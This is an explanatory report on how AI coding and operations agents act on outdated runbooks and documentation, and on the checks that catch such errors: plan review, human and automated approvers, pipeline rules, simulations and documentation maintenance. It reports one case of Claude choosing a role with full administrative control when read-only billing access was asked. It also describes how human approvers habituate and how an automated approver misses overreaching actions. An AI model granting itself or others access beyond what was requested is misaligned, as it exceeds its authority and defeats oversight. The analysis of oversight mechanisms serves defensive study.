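Repairing the record also helped with later tasks. The researchers ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and resetting the files between tasks but keeping the agent's memory. After a repair in the first task, 92.7 per cent of the later tasks ended correctly, compared with 1.0 per cent without any repair and 6.2 per cent with the best of three alternative safeguards.

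### What StateWise needs in order to work

The experiments planted one defect at a time, but the payments runbook contains two bad instructions. Simulated developers answered the questions, and a real developer may be unavailable or may remember the old arrangement. People also had to supply the verifiers, declaring which records each type of action can depend on and how to look up the current value. StateWise got 93.4 per cent right on 106 cases with unfamiliar repositories, tools or types of record, but it had been given a suitable description of each.

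The verifiers matter most in the payments example. The instruction to attach "ops-admin" is decision-critical, because the agent would do something else without it. A verifier that only confirms that the role exists would mark the instruction valid. Catching the problem would require comparing the role's current rights with what the job needs.

A read-only check could not determine whether to follow the port instruction, because people have to decide whether contractors should reach the database. StateWise could ask the database's owner whether the whole internal network should still have access. That question might remind the owner of the contractors, but a request to approve an eight-line firewall rule probably would not.

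### Cheaper checks of what an action assumes

Simpler software can catch premises about what exists. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, describe a program that works out what a coding agent's command takes for granted, for example that a file exists or that a module contains a certain function. It then looks for those things without running the command. For an action $a$ and a current state $s$, it collects the false assumptions:

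$$H(a,s)=\{p\in\varphi(a):\psi(p,s)=\text{false}\}$$

Here $\varphi(a)$ is the set of assumptions behind the action and $\psi$ is the read-only test. If $H$ contains anything, the agent gets a warning that describes the mismatch.

In a test on 2,508 actions, 94 per cent of the program's warnings were right. The published scores imply that it found about 72 per cent of the faulty actions, and a typical check took 1.5 milliseconds. When the program cannot tell whether an assumption holds, it lets the action pass. The results do not separate names that were once correct from names the model invented, so they concern AI errors in general. The program would catch a runbook's reference to a deleted file but would pass "ops-admin" because it exists.

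How an instruction identifies its target also affects whether it fails visibly when it is outdated. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, applied 640 edits to Python files that had changed slightly since the edits were written. When an edit identified its target by line number and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1 per cent of the files were corrupted with no error reported. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never changed the wrong place if the software refused ambiguous matches. They often failed, but the agent could see the failure and try again.

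A runbook could use the same principle. The instruction "Attach ops-admin" is like a line number because it identifies the role without describing it. "Attach ops-admin, which can only restart jobs, write logs and fetch the payments password" also states what the writer assumed the role could do, and software could compare that description with the live policy. Nobody appears to have tried runbooks written this way. Althoubi's checks also do not test whether a change is a good idea.

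### The checks that operations teams already use

Few companies have anything like StateWise, but many companies review plans, require approvals and release changes gradually. The table shows how these checks would probably handle three outdated instructions.

| Check | Refers to something deleted | Attaches "ops-admin" | Opens the port to 10.0.0.0/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Usually catches it | Misses it unless the reviewer looks up the role's rights | Misses it unless the reviewer knows about the contractors |
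| Second person's approval | May catch it | Depends on what that person knows or looks up | Depends on what that person knows |
| Pipeline rule | Usually catches it | Catches it if the rule reads live rights | Catches it if the rule names who may connect |
| Trial in a copy | Catches it if the copy is current | Misses it unless the trial tests for excess rights | Misses it unless the trial tests for unwanted access |
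| Staged release | Catches it at the first system | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |

### Reviewing the plan

A Terraform plan catches stale premises about resources that Terraform manages, because it compares the files with the live system. If an outdated file would recreate a server that already exists or delete one still in use, the reviewer can see that in the list of changes.

The plan can also reveal an unrecorded emergency fix, such as a database rule that somebody narrowed by hand. Since Terraform 0.15.4, the plan explicitly reports objects changed outside Terraform, as IBM's *New Feature* explains. It won't show these changes if somebody has turned off the refresh.

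Engineers should also check the final plan again before applying it, because colleagues may have changed the system since the preview, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. Saving the plan to a file guarantees that Terraform applies the changes the team approved, even if another machine applies them later. But if contractors join the network between the approval and the release, the approval may no longer make sense, even though the plan would look the same.

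An outage at AWS on 20 October 2025 shows what can happen when a check comes too early, though it involved neither an AI tool nor a wiki. Automated programs called DNS Enactors apply plans that list the network addresses of AWS services. According to AWS, each program checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. One program ran into long delays after this check, and another applied a newer plan in the meantime. The slow program then applied its old plan, relying on a check that had been correct when made but was now out of date. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that a clean-up step then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB, a widely used AWS database, in one region.

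### A second person's approval

Human approval is the only one of these checks that can use facts nobody has written down, such as the contractors' arrival. But reviewers may approve out of habit or check the change against the same outdated runbook.

#### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

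The testers were not working on their own projects, so engineers protecting a real payments system may be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing these requests with an automated approver. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, while attaching an existing role looks routine.

Reports from users show similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports involved both problems.

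Code review may also become less thorough over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in *Habituation at the Gate*. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and the agents may have improved.

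Asking users for approval less often might help. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they find more errors in them, because some of the rejections surely reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste.

#### Two people and one old document

If two reviewers each find 70 per cent of errors and work independently, together they should find

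$$1-(1-0.7)^2=0.91$$

or 91 per cent. This calculation, from Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, fails if both reviewers miss the same errors. Two engineers who compare a change with the payments runbook will both find that it matches.

Hospitals have studied this problem because many require two nurses to check a child's medicine. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 (1.0 per cent) got an independent one. For 92.5 per cent, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Among the doses that required it, double-checking had no significant association with fewer errors. The study did not assign checks at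 random, and 36 independent checks are too few to show how well such checks work.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* quotes a nurse who assumed a dose was still correct because it had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". People could make the same assumption about many old runbooks. Even a check that covers the faulty step can miss the fault. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double-check could have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient, although the nurses had discussed the faulty step in 14 cases.

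Cymek's own experiment is more encouraging. Participants searched images for rare targets, and some saw marks they believed a colleague had made. These second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. In the final part, where the supposed colleague had marked nothing, pairs still found an average of 6.1 of nine targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone.

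The second inspectors could look at the image as well as the marks. An engineer who reviews a change with only the runbook and the agent's explanation can't check either against the actual system. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research, recommends that the second nurse check the medicine against the original order before looking at the first nurse's work. Before opening the runbook, a reviewer could likewise look up which rights "ops-admin" currently has and which the payments job needs.

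#### Automated approvers

Fatigue doesn't affect an automated approver, and Anthropic's version blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to its testers. It also stopped a change inside the company, similar to the payments example, in which Claude chose a role with full administrative control after somebody asked for read-only access to billing.

Stale premises are harder for the approver to catch because it sees very little. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A malicious web page or an outdated runbook that the agent found by itself therefore cannot influence the approver, but the approver also cannot compare the runbook with the live system.

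An early version of the approver missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. If an engineer writes "repair the job as the runbook describes", the same error could occur with "ops-admin".

Asking another model to review the work may not help much if that model lacks the same fact. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reviewing models found 40 to 50 per cent of factual errors but only 9 to 18 per cent of the errors classed as contextual. A reviewer in a fresh session found 13 per cent of the contextual errors. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

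### Rules that the pipeline enforces

A pipeline rule applies to every change, however many came before it. For the payments system, the pipeline could reject any role that gives a job administrator rights and any firewall rule that lets anything other than the payments job reach the database. These rules would stop both bad instructions even if no one noticed that the runbook was out of date.

The role rule has to look up the live permissions, because a list of approved role names can be as outdated as the runbook. The firewall rule has to specify who should connect. "Allow only internal addresses" would probably have seemed sufficient before the contractors joined, but it would accept 10.0.0.0/8.

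AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends storing approved settings as code, because drift detection software has nothing to compare against if those settings exist only in a wiki. The guidance mainly concerns agents' own settings, such as their prompts and tool permissions. It also suggests comparing the development, test and production systems on a schedule to find differences that have built up over months. That would reveal that "ops-admin" had gained rights in production but not in the test system, but it would miss the change if the administrator had made it in every system.

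### Trying the change in a copy

Some wrong premises become visible only when a change runs. An old runbook may recommend restarting a service that no other service used at the time, but that three others now depend on. Testing the restart in a copy of the system can show those three services slowing down.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built such a trial into a system called GuardedAct. A language model receives a diagnosis and suggests repairs from five types: restarting a service, draining it, moving its traffic elsewhere, limiting its traffic, or restoring an earlier configuration. GuardedAct simulates each repair with simple stand-ins for the real services and replays the last five minutes of measurements. It then estimates the repair's blast radius:

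$$B(a)=\sum_{s\in N} w(s)\,p(s\mid a)$$

$N$ contains the services within three steps of the target on a map of dependencies, $w(s)$ is a service's share of the traffic, and $p(s\mid a)$ is the fraction of the simulation during which repair $a$ slows that service or causes errors. A second formula combines this with $r(a)$, a score from 0 to 1 for how easily somebody could undo the repair:

$$RC(a)=1-\frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,(1-r(a))$$

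$B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the suggested repairs. GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if $RC$ is at least 0.6, and otherwise sends it to a person.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on a demonstration social network with five planted faults and 100 trials of each.

| Method | Recovered | Healthy services harmed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s |
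| Fixed rules for each fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s |
| Model limited to five types of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s |

GuardedAct sent 35 per cent of its repairs to people. More than half of the reduction in harm came from limiting the model to five types of repair. Such a limit is much easier to build than a simulator and works somewhat like limits on an agent's access.

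Lowering the threshold to 0.3, so that more repairs ran automatically, raised recovery to 94 per cent but also raised harm to 12 per cent. Removing the threshold altogether lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a very low threshold is almost the same as none.

The second formula also has a weakness, because it always lets GuardedAct restore an earlier configuration without asking, even one that is out of date. Restoring a configuration has a reversibility score of 0.90, so its $RC$ can never fall below 0.90, however large the blast radius. If a security engineer narrowed the database rule yesterday, restoring last week's configuration would reopen the port.

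Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct assumes a complete map of dependencies. That map can be out of date too. If somebody connected a new service last week and the map doesn't include it, the simulation will show no harm to that service. A repair that looks safe can also run on the wrong service if the diagnosis was wrong.

Trials of this kind measure speed and errors, and both bad payments instructions would score well because the job would start working again. To catch them, the team would have to include attempts that should fail, such as connecting to the database from a contractor's laptop or using the job's role to read personnel records. Those attempts are easier to think of when they test rights that no job should have than when they test a network that everyone still trusts.

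### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a team applies a change to a few systems and watches them before continuing with the rest. This limits the damage when a stale premise causes a visible failure. Suppose a team applies a template for 40 services to two of them first and waits an hour. If the new setting refers to a deleted server, the two services break and the team stops. If the setting opens a port too widely, nothing breaks, and the team applies it to the other 38 services after the hour is up.

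A company can also limit how much any one component can change at once, which helps even when nobody knows which premise is wrong. After its October outage, AWS planned to cap the capacity that a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, according to InfoQ (2025). A company could similarly limit the number of jobs to which an agent may attach a role each hour. The first few jobs would still get "ops-admin", but somebody would have time to notice the mistake before the rest got it too.

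Rollback restores an earlier configuration, but only if someone notices the problem. Reading back the result won't reveal it if the result is what the agent intended. Rollback also can't undo everything. Detaching "ops-admin" ends the job's administrator rights but leaves any user accounts created with them. Closing the port doesn't recover payment records that someone has already copied. Neither step changes the runbook, so the next agent that looks up how to repair the payments job will find the same two instructions.

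## How much internal documentation is out of date, and can it be kept current?

Nobody appears to have measured how much of companies' private documentation is out of date. The best figures come from instruction files in public code repositories, where researchers can compare the text with the code. Two studies from 2026 suggest that about 1 per cent of the checkable statements in those files are outdated at any one time. Because each file contains many statements, a much larger share of projects has at least one outdated statement.

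### Names and folders that no longer exist

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used DOCER, an existing program for checking wikis and README files (the introductory pages of code projects). They applied it to instruction files without changing its rules:

1. DOCER extracts every piece of text from the current file that looks like the name of a function, script, folder or other code element.
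2. It searches for each name in the source code as it was when somebody first committed the file.
3. It searches again in today's code.
4. It flags a name as stale if the old code contains it and today's code does not. It discards names that appear in neither.

In a random sample of 356 public repositories, DOCER confirmed 18,048 names in the old code, of which 230 (1.3 per cent) had since disappeared. These stale names came from 82 of the repositories (23.0 per cent), at least half of which had only one.

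One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 to be stale, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. Many false alarms were ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. If that sample is typical, about 0.8 per cent of the confirmed names were stale, and the share of affected repositories was probably between 15 and 23 per cent. But DOCER also misses names added to the file in later edits, so the true share could be higher. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0 per cent as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

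The larger blind spot is that DOCER only tests whether a name exists, so it would pass the payments runbook.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of folders and files in 3,346 open-source projects. Their program could not find 5.3 per cent of these paths, but in a manual check of a sample, fewer than half of the missing paths were real errors. Many of the others were examples or referred to something outside the repository. The estimated error rate was therefore 2.2 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for README files. More than half of the errors had been wrong from the start, for example because the file described a folder that the team planned but never built. Only about 1 per cent of all paths had once been correct but were now outdated.

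The researchers also followed 44,732 paths that were correct when written, and about 1 per cent went stale per month. Developers fixed 61 per cent of the stale paths, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been out of date for a median of 59 days when the study ended. The researchers observed the typical path for only 1.7 months, so these rates may not apply to a five-year-old wiki page.

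Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, at least 33 (18 per cent) were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code. One file contained a rule against using a user-interface library that the program still imported in 132 places, with a note that the team was removing it. That rule was still current because it described what the team was working towards. An automated clean-up that treated every mismatch between rules and code as outdated text could delete rules that a team had only just adopted.

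### Files that nobody edits

Other researchers count edits, which is easier than checking accuracy. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 441 private repositories from 27 companies, only 217 of which had any AI configuration files. Developers had committed 73.8 per cent of these files once and never changed them. An unedited file can still be accurate, especially if it is new, so this figure doesn't measure how many files are outdated. The study's history covers about 14 months.

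Many agent configuration files have never been edited, probably in large part because they are new. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), 58 per cent of 6,145 files had exactly one commit, but two-thirds of the files were less than six months old. Ghimire and Damian found that developers had never edited 38 per cent of the files in their sample. Developers edit the files in popular projects more often. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), dos Santos, Costa and colleagues counted 760 commits to 100 files. *Agent READMEs* describes frequent small additions in its sample of 2,303 files. Such additions do not show that a file is accurate, since a developer can add a line without rereading the others.

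Even a neglected AI configuration file may be better than none. In a separate sample of open-source projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that after teams adopted coding agents, code complexity rose by 27 per cent in teams with these files and by 53 per cent in teams without them. The comparison is observational, and more disciplined teams may be more likely to write such files.

### Private wikis and runbooks

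Evidence about private documentation is mostly descriptive. The ATLAS experiment, a large physics collaboration at the CERN laboratory, has an internal wiki of more than 35,000 pages. *chATLAS* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant that searches this wiki, reports that much of the material is outdated because people seldom revise or retire pages after their authors move on. The paper does not estimate what share is outdated.

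Measuring how much internal documentation is out of date would be harder than checking instruction files. A researcher would need access to both the wiki and the live systems, and many statements on a wiki page describe things that software can't look up. The 1 per cent figure for instruction files therefore can't be applied to runbooks, where the true figure could be much higher.

### Finding gaps in resolved tickets

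A company can at least compare an answer based on its documentation with what an engineer eventually did. Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap: A Deployed Multi-Agent System for Documentation Maintenance*, reports on such a system at Amazon. (An unrelated paper called *Mind the Gap* concerns facts that change between a check and an action.) The system handled support tickets for a service that runs A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users. It works in four steps:

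1. An agent drafts an answer to the ticket using only the documentation.
2. An engineer resolves the ticket.
3. A second agent compares the two and records what the documentation lacked.
4. Another agent drafts a correction, which an engineer must approve.

In one ticket, a user asked why an analysis job had disappeared. The agent suggested that a newer process had replaced the job or that the default view was hiding it. The engineer found that maintenance had reset the machine and that the restarted job had an undocumented time limit.

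Over 43 days, the system processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. For 35 of the repaired gaps, the agent answered the original ticket again with the corrected documentation. A panel of three language models preferred the new answer in 71.4 per cent of cases, and a person who judged the same pairs largely agreed. This shows that the corrections helped with the tickets that prompted them, but Masoero did not test them on new questions. Drafting a correction took less than five minutes. Nobody measured how long engineers spent reviewing the drafts, so it is unclear whether the system saves work.

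More than 90 per cent of the gaps were missing information. The rest, at most nine cases, were outdated, contradictory or vague passages and broken links. These figures may understate the problem of stale documentation, because the service had well-structured documentation and the method finds only errors that a ticket exposes.

The system also relies on the engineer being right. Suppose the agent reads the payments runbook and recommends "ops-admin", and the engineer attaches that role and closes the ticket. The system would count the match as evidence that the runbook is sufficient.

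### Adding text without removing it

D'Antonio and Xie built a similar loop for the runbooks at Amazon Web Services. When a ticket closed, an agent compared its first assessment with the actual resolution and suggested edits. Besides the error about the log file that did not exist, the agent made an irrelevant suggestion during an incident caused by an undocumented internal library, after finding a loosely related runbook on "dependency issues". D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because doing so can reinforce its own bad solutions.

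Engineers made the final decision on every edit, but they had little time for this when they were busiest. In one week with 27 tickets they made two changes to the runbooks, and in another with 21 tickets they made none. The total number of changes is uncertain because the paper reports 28 over 17 weeks, but its weekly figures add up to 49, including 28 in the first eight weeks.

D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026), in *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, found that the runbook collection grew from 57 to 78 documents in those 17 weeks and its word count rose by 36 per cent. The share of imperative verbs fell by 23 per cent, and vague words such as "may" and "likely" became 10 per cent more frequent. D'Antonio and colleagues warn against reading these changes as a loss of quality. But every added sentence can become outdated, and the agent had no procedure for finding old advice to remove.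 Some of the engineers suggested scheduling the agent to compare the runbooks with the live system.

### Letting the system delete entries

Vigil, which ByteDance uses for customer support in its cloud business, does remove old entries. Liu, He and Zhang (2026), in *Help Without Being Asked*, explain that it stays in a support chat after a human analyst joins, answers questions it can handle, and learns from the analyst's replies. Afterwards, an agent reviews the answers that nobody explicitly accepted:

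- If the analyst agreed, or nobody returned to the topic, Vigil keeps the entry behind the answer.
- If the analyst's answer differed slightly, Vigil updates the entry.
- If the conversation showed that the answer was completely wrong, Vigil deletes the entry.

The researchers tested this on 300 conversations and used a language model to judge the answers. When Vigil ran on the model that ByteDance uses in production, 59.1 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 40.9 per cent without the review and 15.4 per cent without any learned knowledge. The researchers did not separate the effect of deleting outdated entries from that of improving incomplete ones.

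Treating silence as approval is risky because a customer who follows bad advice and leaves the chat counts as a success. If Vigil recommended "ops-admin", the payments job would work, nobody would raise the topic again, and the entry would stay.

Vigil also stores temporary advice. When a host machine failed in June 2025, engineers told a customer to move the service manually to a reserve machine while they prepared a lasting fix. Vigil saved this workaround and correctly offered it to another customer later that day. The lasting fix would presumably have made this advice outdated, but Vigil reviews an entry only after using it in an answer, so someone may have to receive the old advice before Vigil can remove it.

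### Treating past incidents as hypotheses

Diviner, which investigates the causes of incidents at Meta, has a stricter rule for old knowledge. It may use past incidents to decide what causes to consider or tests to run, but must base its conclusions only on evidence from the current incident. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopted this rule in *Diviner* because a method for investigating a fault often stays useful after the cause has changed.

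The software enforces part of the rule. It stores each observation with its source, time range and outcome, and it does not treat a failed query as evidence that there is no problem. If an old incident record suggested missing permissions as the cause for the payments job, Diviner would have to check the job's current permissions. It would leave the repair to an engineer, because it only gives advice.

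The effect of the rule itself is less clear, because it was tested together with the other features of Diviner's software. In a controlled comparison, adding the software to a Claude agent raised the score for identifying the exact cause by 11 percentage points and halved the time taken. The score for supporting claims with evidence did not clearly change, although it was 11 points higher in Meta's operational configuration.

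Each of Diviner's stored procedures has an owner, a version and a defined scope. When reviews reveal a recurring gap, the system proposes a change and tests it on saved data from earlier incidents. The owner decides whether to publish it. Owners accepted 90 per cent of the proposals that reached them. Updated procedures scored 20 to 40 per cent higher than before. Ghosh and colleagues say this does not yet show a lasting benefit, because few incidents followed the changes and the mix of incidents may have shifted.

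### Practical ways to keep pages current

The simplest method is to give every page an owner and a review date. The owner should be a team because individual authors leave, as happened with the ATLAS wiki. Even then, if an administrator outside the payments team changes "ops-admin", the team would have no reason to reread its runbook before the next review.

A rough calculation shows what the interval costs. If statements go stale at a rate $\lambda$ per month and a team reviews them every $T$ months, the average share of outdated statements is about

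$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If documentation goes out of date at the 1 per cent monthly rate from open-source projects and is reviewed every six months, an average of 3 per cent would be out of date at any time. The real share would be higher if reviewers missed errors or if runbooks went out of date faster than folder names do.

Checks that run when the system changes can shorten the delay. Ghimire and Damian found that developers mostly either correct a path when they make the change or never correct it, so a reminder is useful at that point. A check like DOCER can run in a CI/CD pipeline and flag an instruction file when somebody deletes a function the file mentions. The pipeline should also check new text, since more than half of the wrong paths were wrong from the start.

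To keep prose documentation current, a company needs a list of which pages depend on which parts of the system. Masoero's system had such a list for 21 documents. Whenever someone merged code in one of 18 watched packages, a language model judged whether the related pages were still correct. The model found no problems in 43 days, possibly because the list was too short. If a company linked the "ops-admin" role to the payments runbook, an administrator who widened the role would trigger a review of the page. The contractors' arrival might not trigger a review, because a company can let people onto its network without changing code.

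Some documentation can be generated automatically. A script could read the current permissions of "ops-admin" from the live system every night and write them into the runbook, so anyone who opened it would see that the role has administrator rights. But the script can't determine which rights the payments job should have.

Teams can also rehearse a runbook in a test system, so that a deleted server or withdrawn command causes an error there rather than during an outage. Like other trials in a copy, an ordinary rehearsal would miss both payments instructions. Diviner's tests on saved incident data are also a kind of rehearsal, but Ghosh and colleagues note that the tests cannot reproduce live permissions or timing. A procedure that would have worked in last year's incident may also not suit this year's system. There seem to be no published figures on how many outdated steps rehearsals find.

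When nobody needs a procedure any more, staff should retire its page and remove it from the search index. A warning at the top of the page is not enough, because an agent may retrieve only a passage from further down. If engineers still need the procedure, correcting it is safer than deleting it, since coding agents sometimes guessed the old path after researchers removed the line that gave it. Diviner lets staff disable an old procedure for future investigations while keeping the record of past investigations that used it.

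### Why dates are a weak guide

Filtering by age is a practical way to handle thousands of pages. *chATLAS* uses a cut-off based on the date of the last modification, which keeps many unmaintained pages out of the assistant's answers. However, it also excludes old pages that are still right. For example, a page explaining why a team chose a certain database may need no edits for ten years.

Recently written documentation can also be wrong. Among the paths that went stale in Ghimire and Damian's study, half did so within 20 days of being written, and 59 per cent within a month. The short observation period exaggerates how quickly paths go stale, because a path that would fail after two years could not appear in the data. Still, code often changes soon after somebody describes it, perhaps because the description and the change are part of the same reorganisation.

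A more useful check compares the date someone last verified the page with the date the thing it describes last changed. If an administrator edited "ops-admin" in May and someone last verified the runbook in March, the runbook needs another look, even if somebody corrected a typo in it in June. Many alerts based on this check would be false alarms, because most changes to a role or server do not affect every page that mentions it.

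### Fix the documents first, or assume they are wrong?

Masoero argues for maintaining documentation as systematically as code, because people and agents treat it as authoritative. A wrong page can mislead everyone who reads it, so a single correction can help them all. When researchers fixed the outdated paths in instruction files, coding agents never used the old ones. Verification, by contrast, adds work to every task, as the extra model calls in the calendar and mail experiments showed.

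But maintenance will always leave some errors. If 3 per cent of statements are outdated and a repair depends on five of them, the chance that at least one is outdated is

$$1-0.97^5\approx 0.14$$

or 14 per cent, assuming that errors are independent. An agent that is about to grant access cannot tell from the text which repairs are affected. This favours Diviner's approach of checking the current state every time, at least for actions that could do serious damage.

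Checking the live system can't replace documentation, though, because the system shows only what exists, not what should exist. If a company stopped maintaining its documents because agents check everything anyway, the agents would have no written standard to check against.

It therefore makes sense for pages to link to facts that software can read, such as a role's current rights, or to include them automatically. Agents can look up the same facts before acting, and engineers can then spend their limited time documenting purposes, limits and reasons, which only people can supply.

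Organisations should also introduce verification before they try to correct all their documentation. An organisation with 35,000 wiki pages cannot correct them all before its staff start using AI tools, but it can soon require a check against the live system before any action that grants access, opens a network or deletes data. When a check contradicts a page, the page goes back to its owner for correction, so the pages that agents rely on for risky actions get corrected first.
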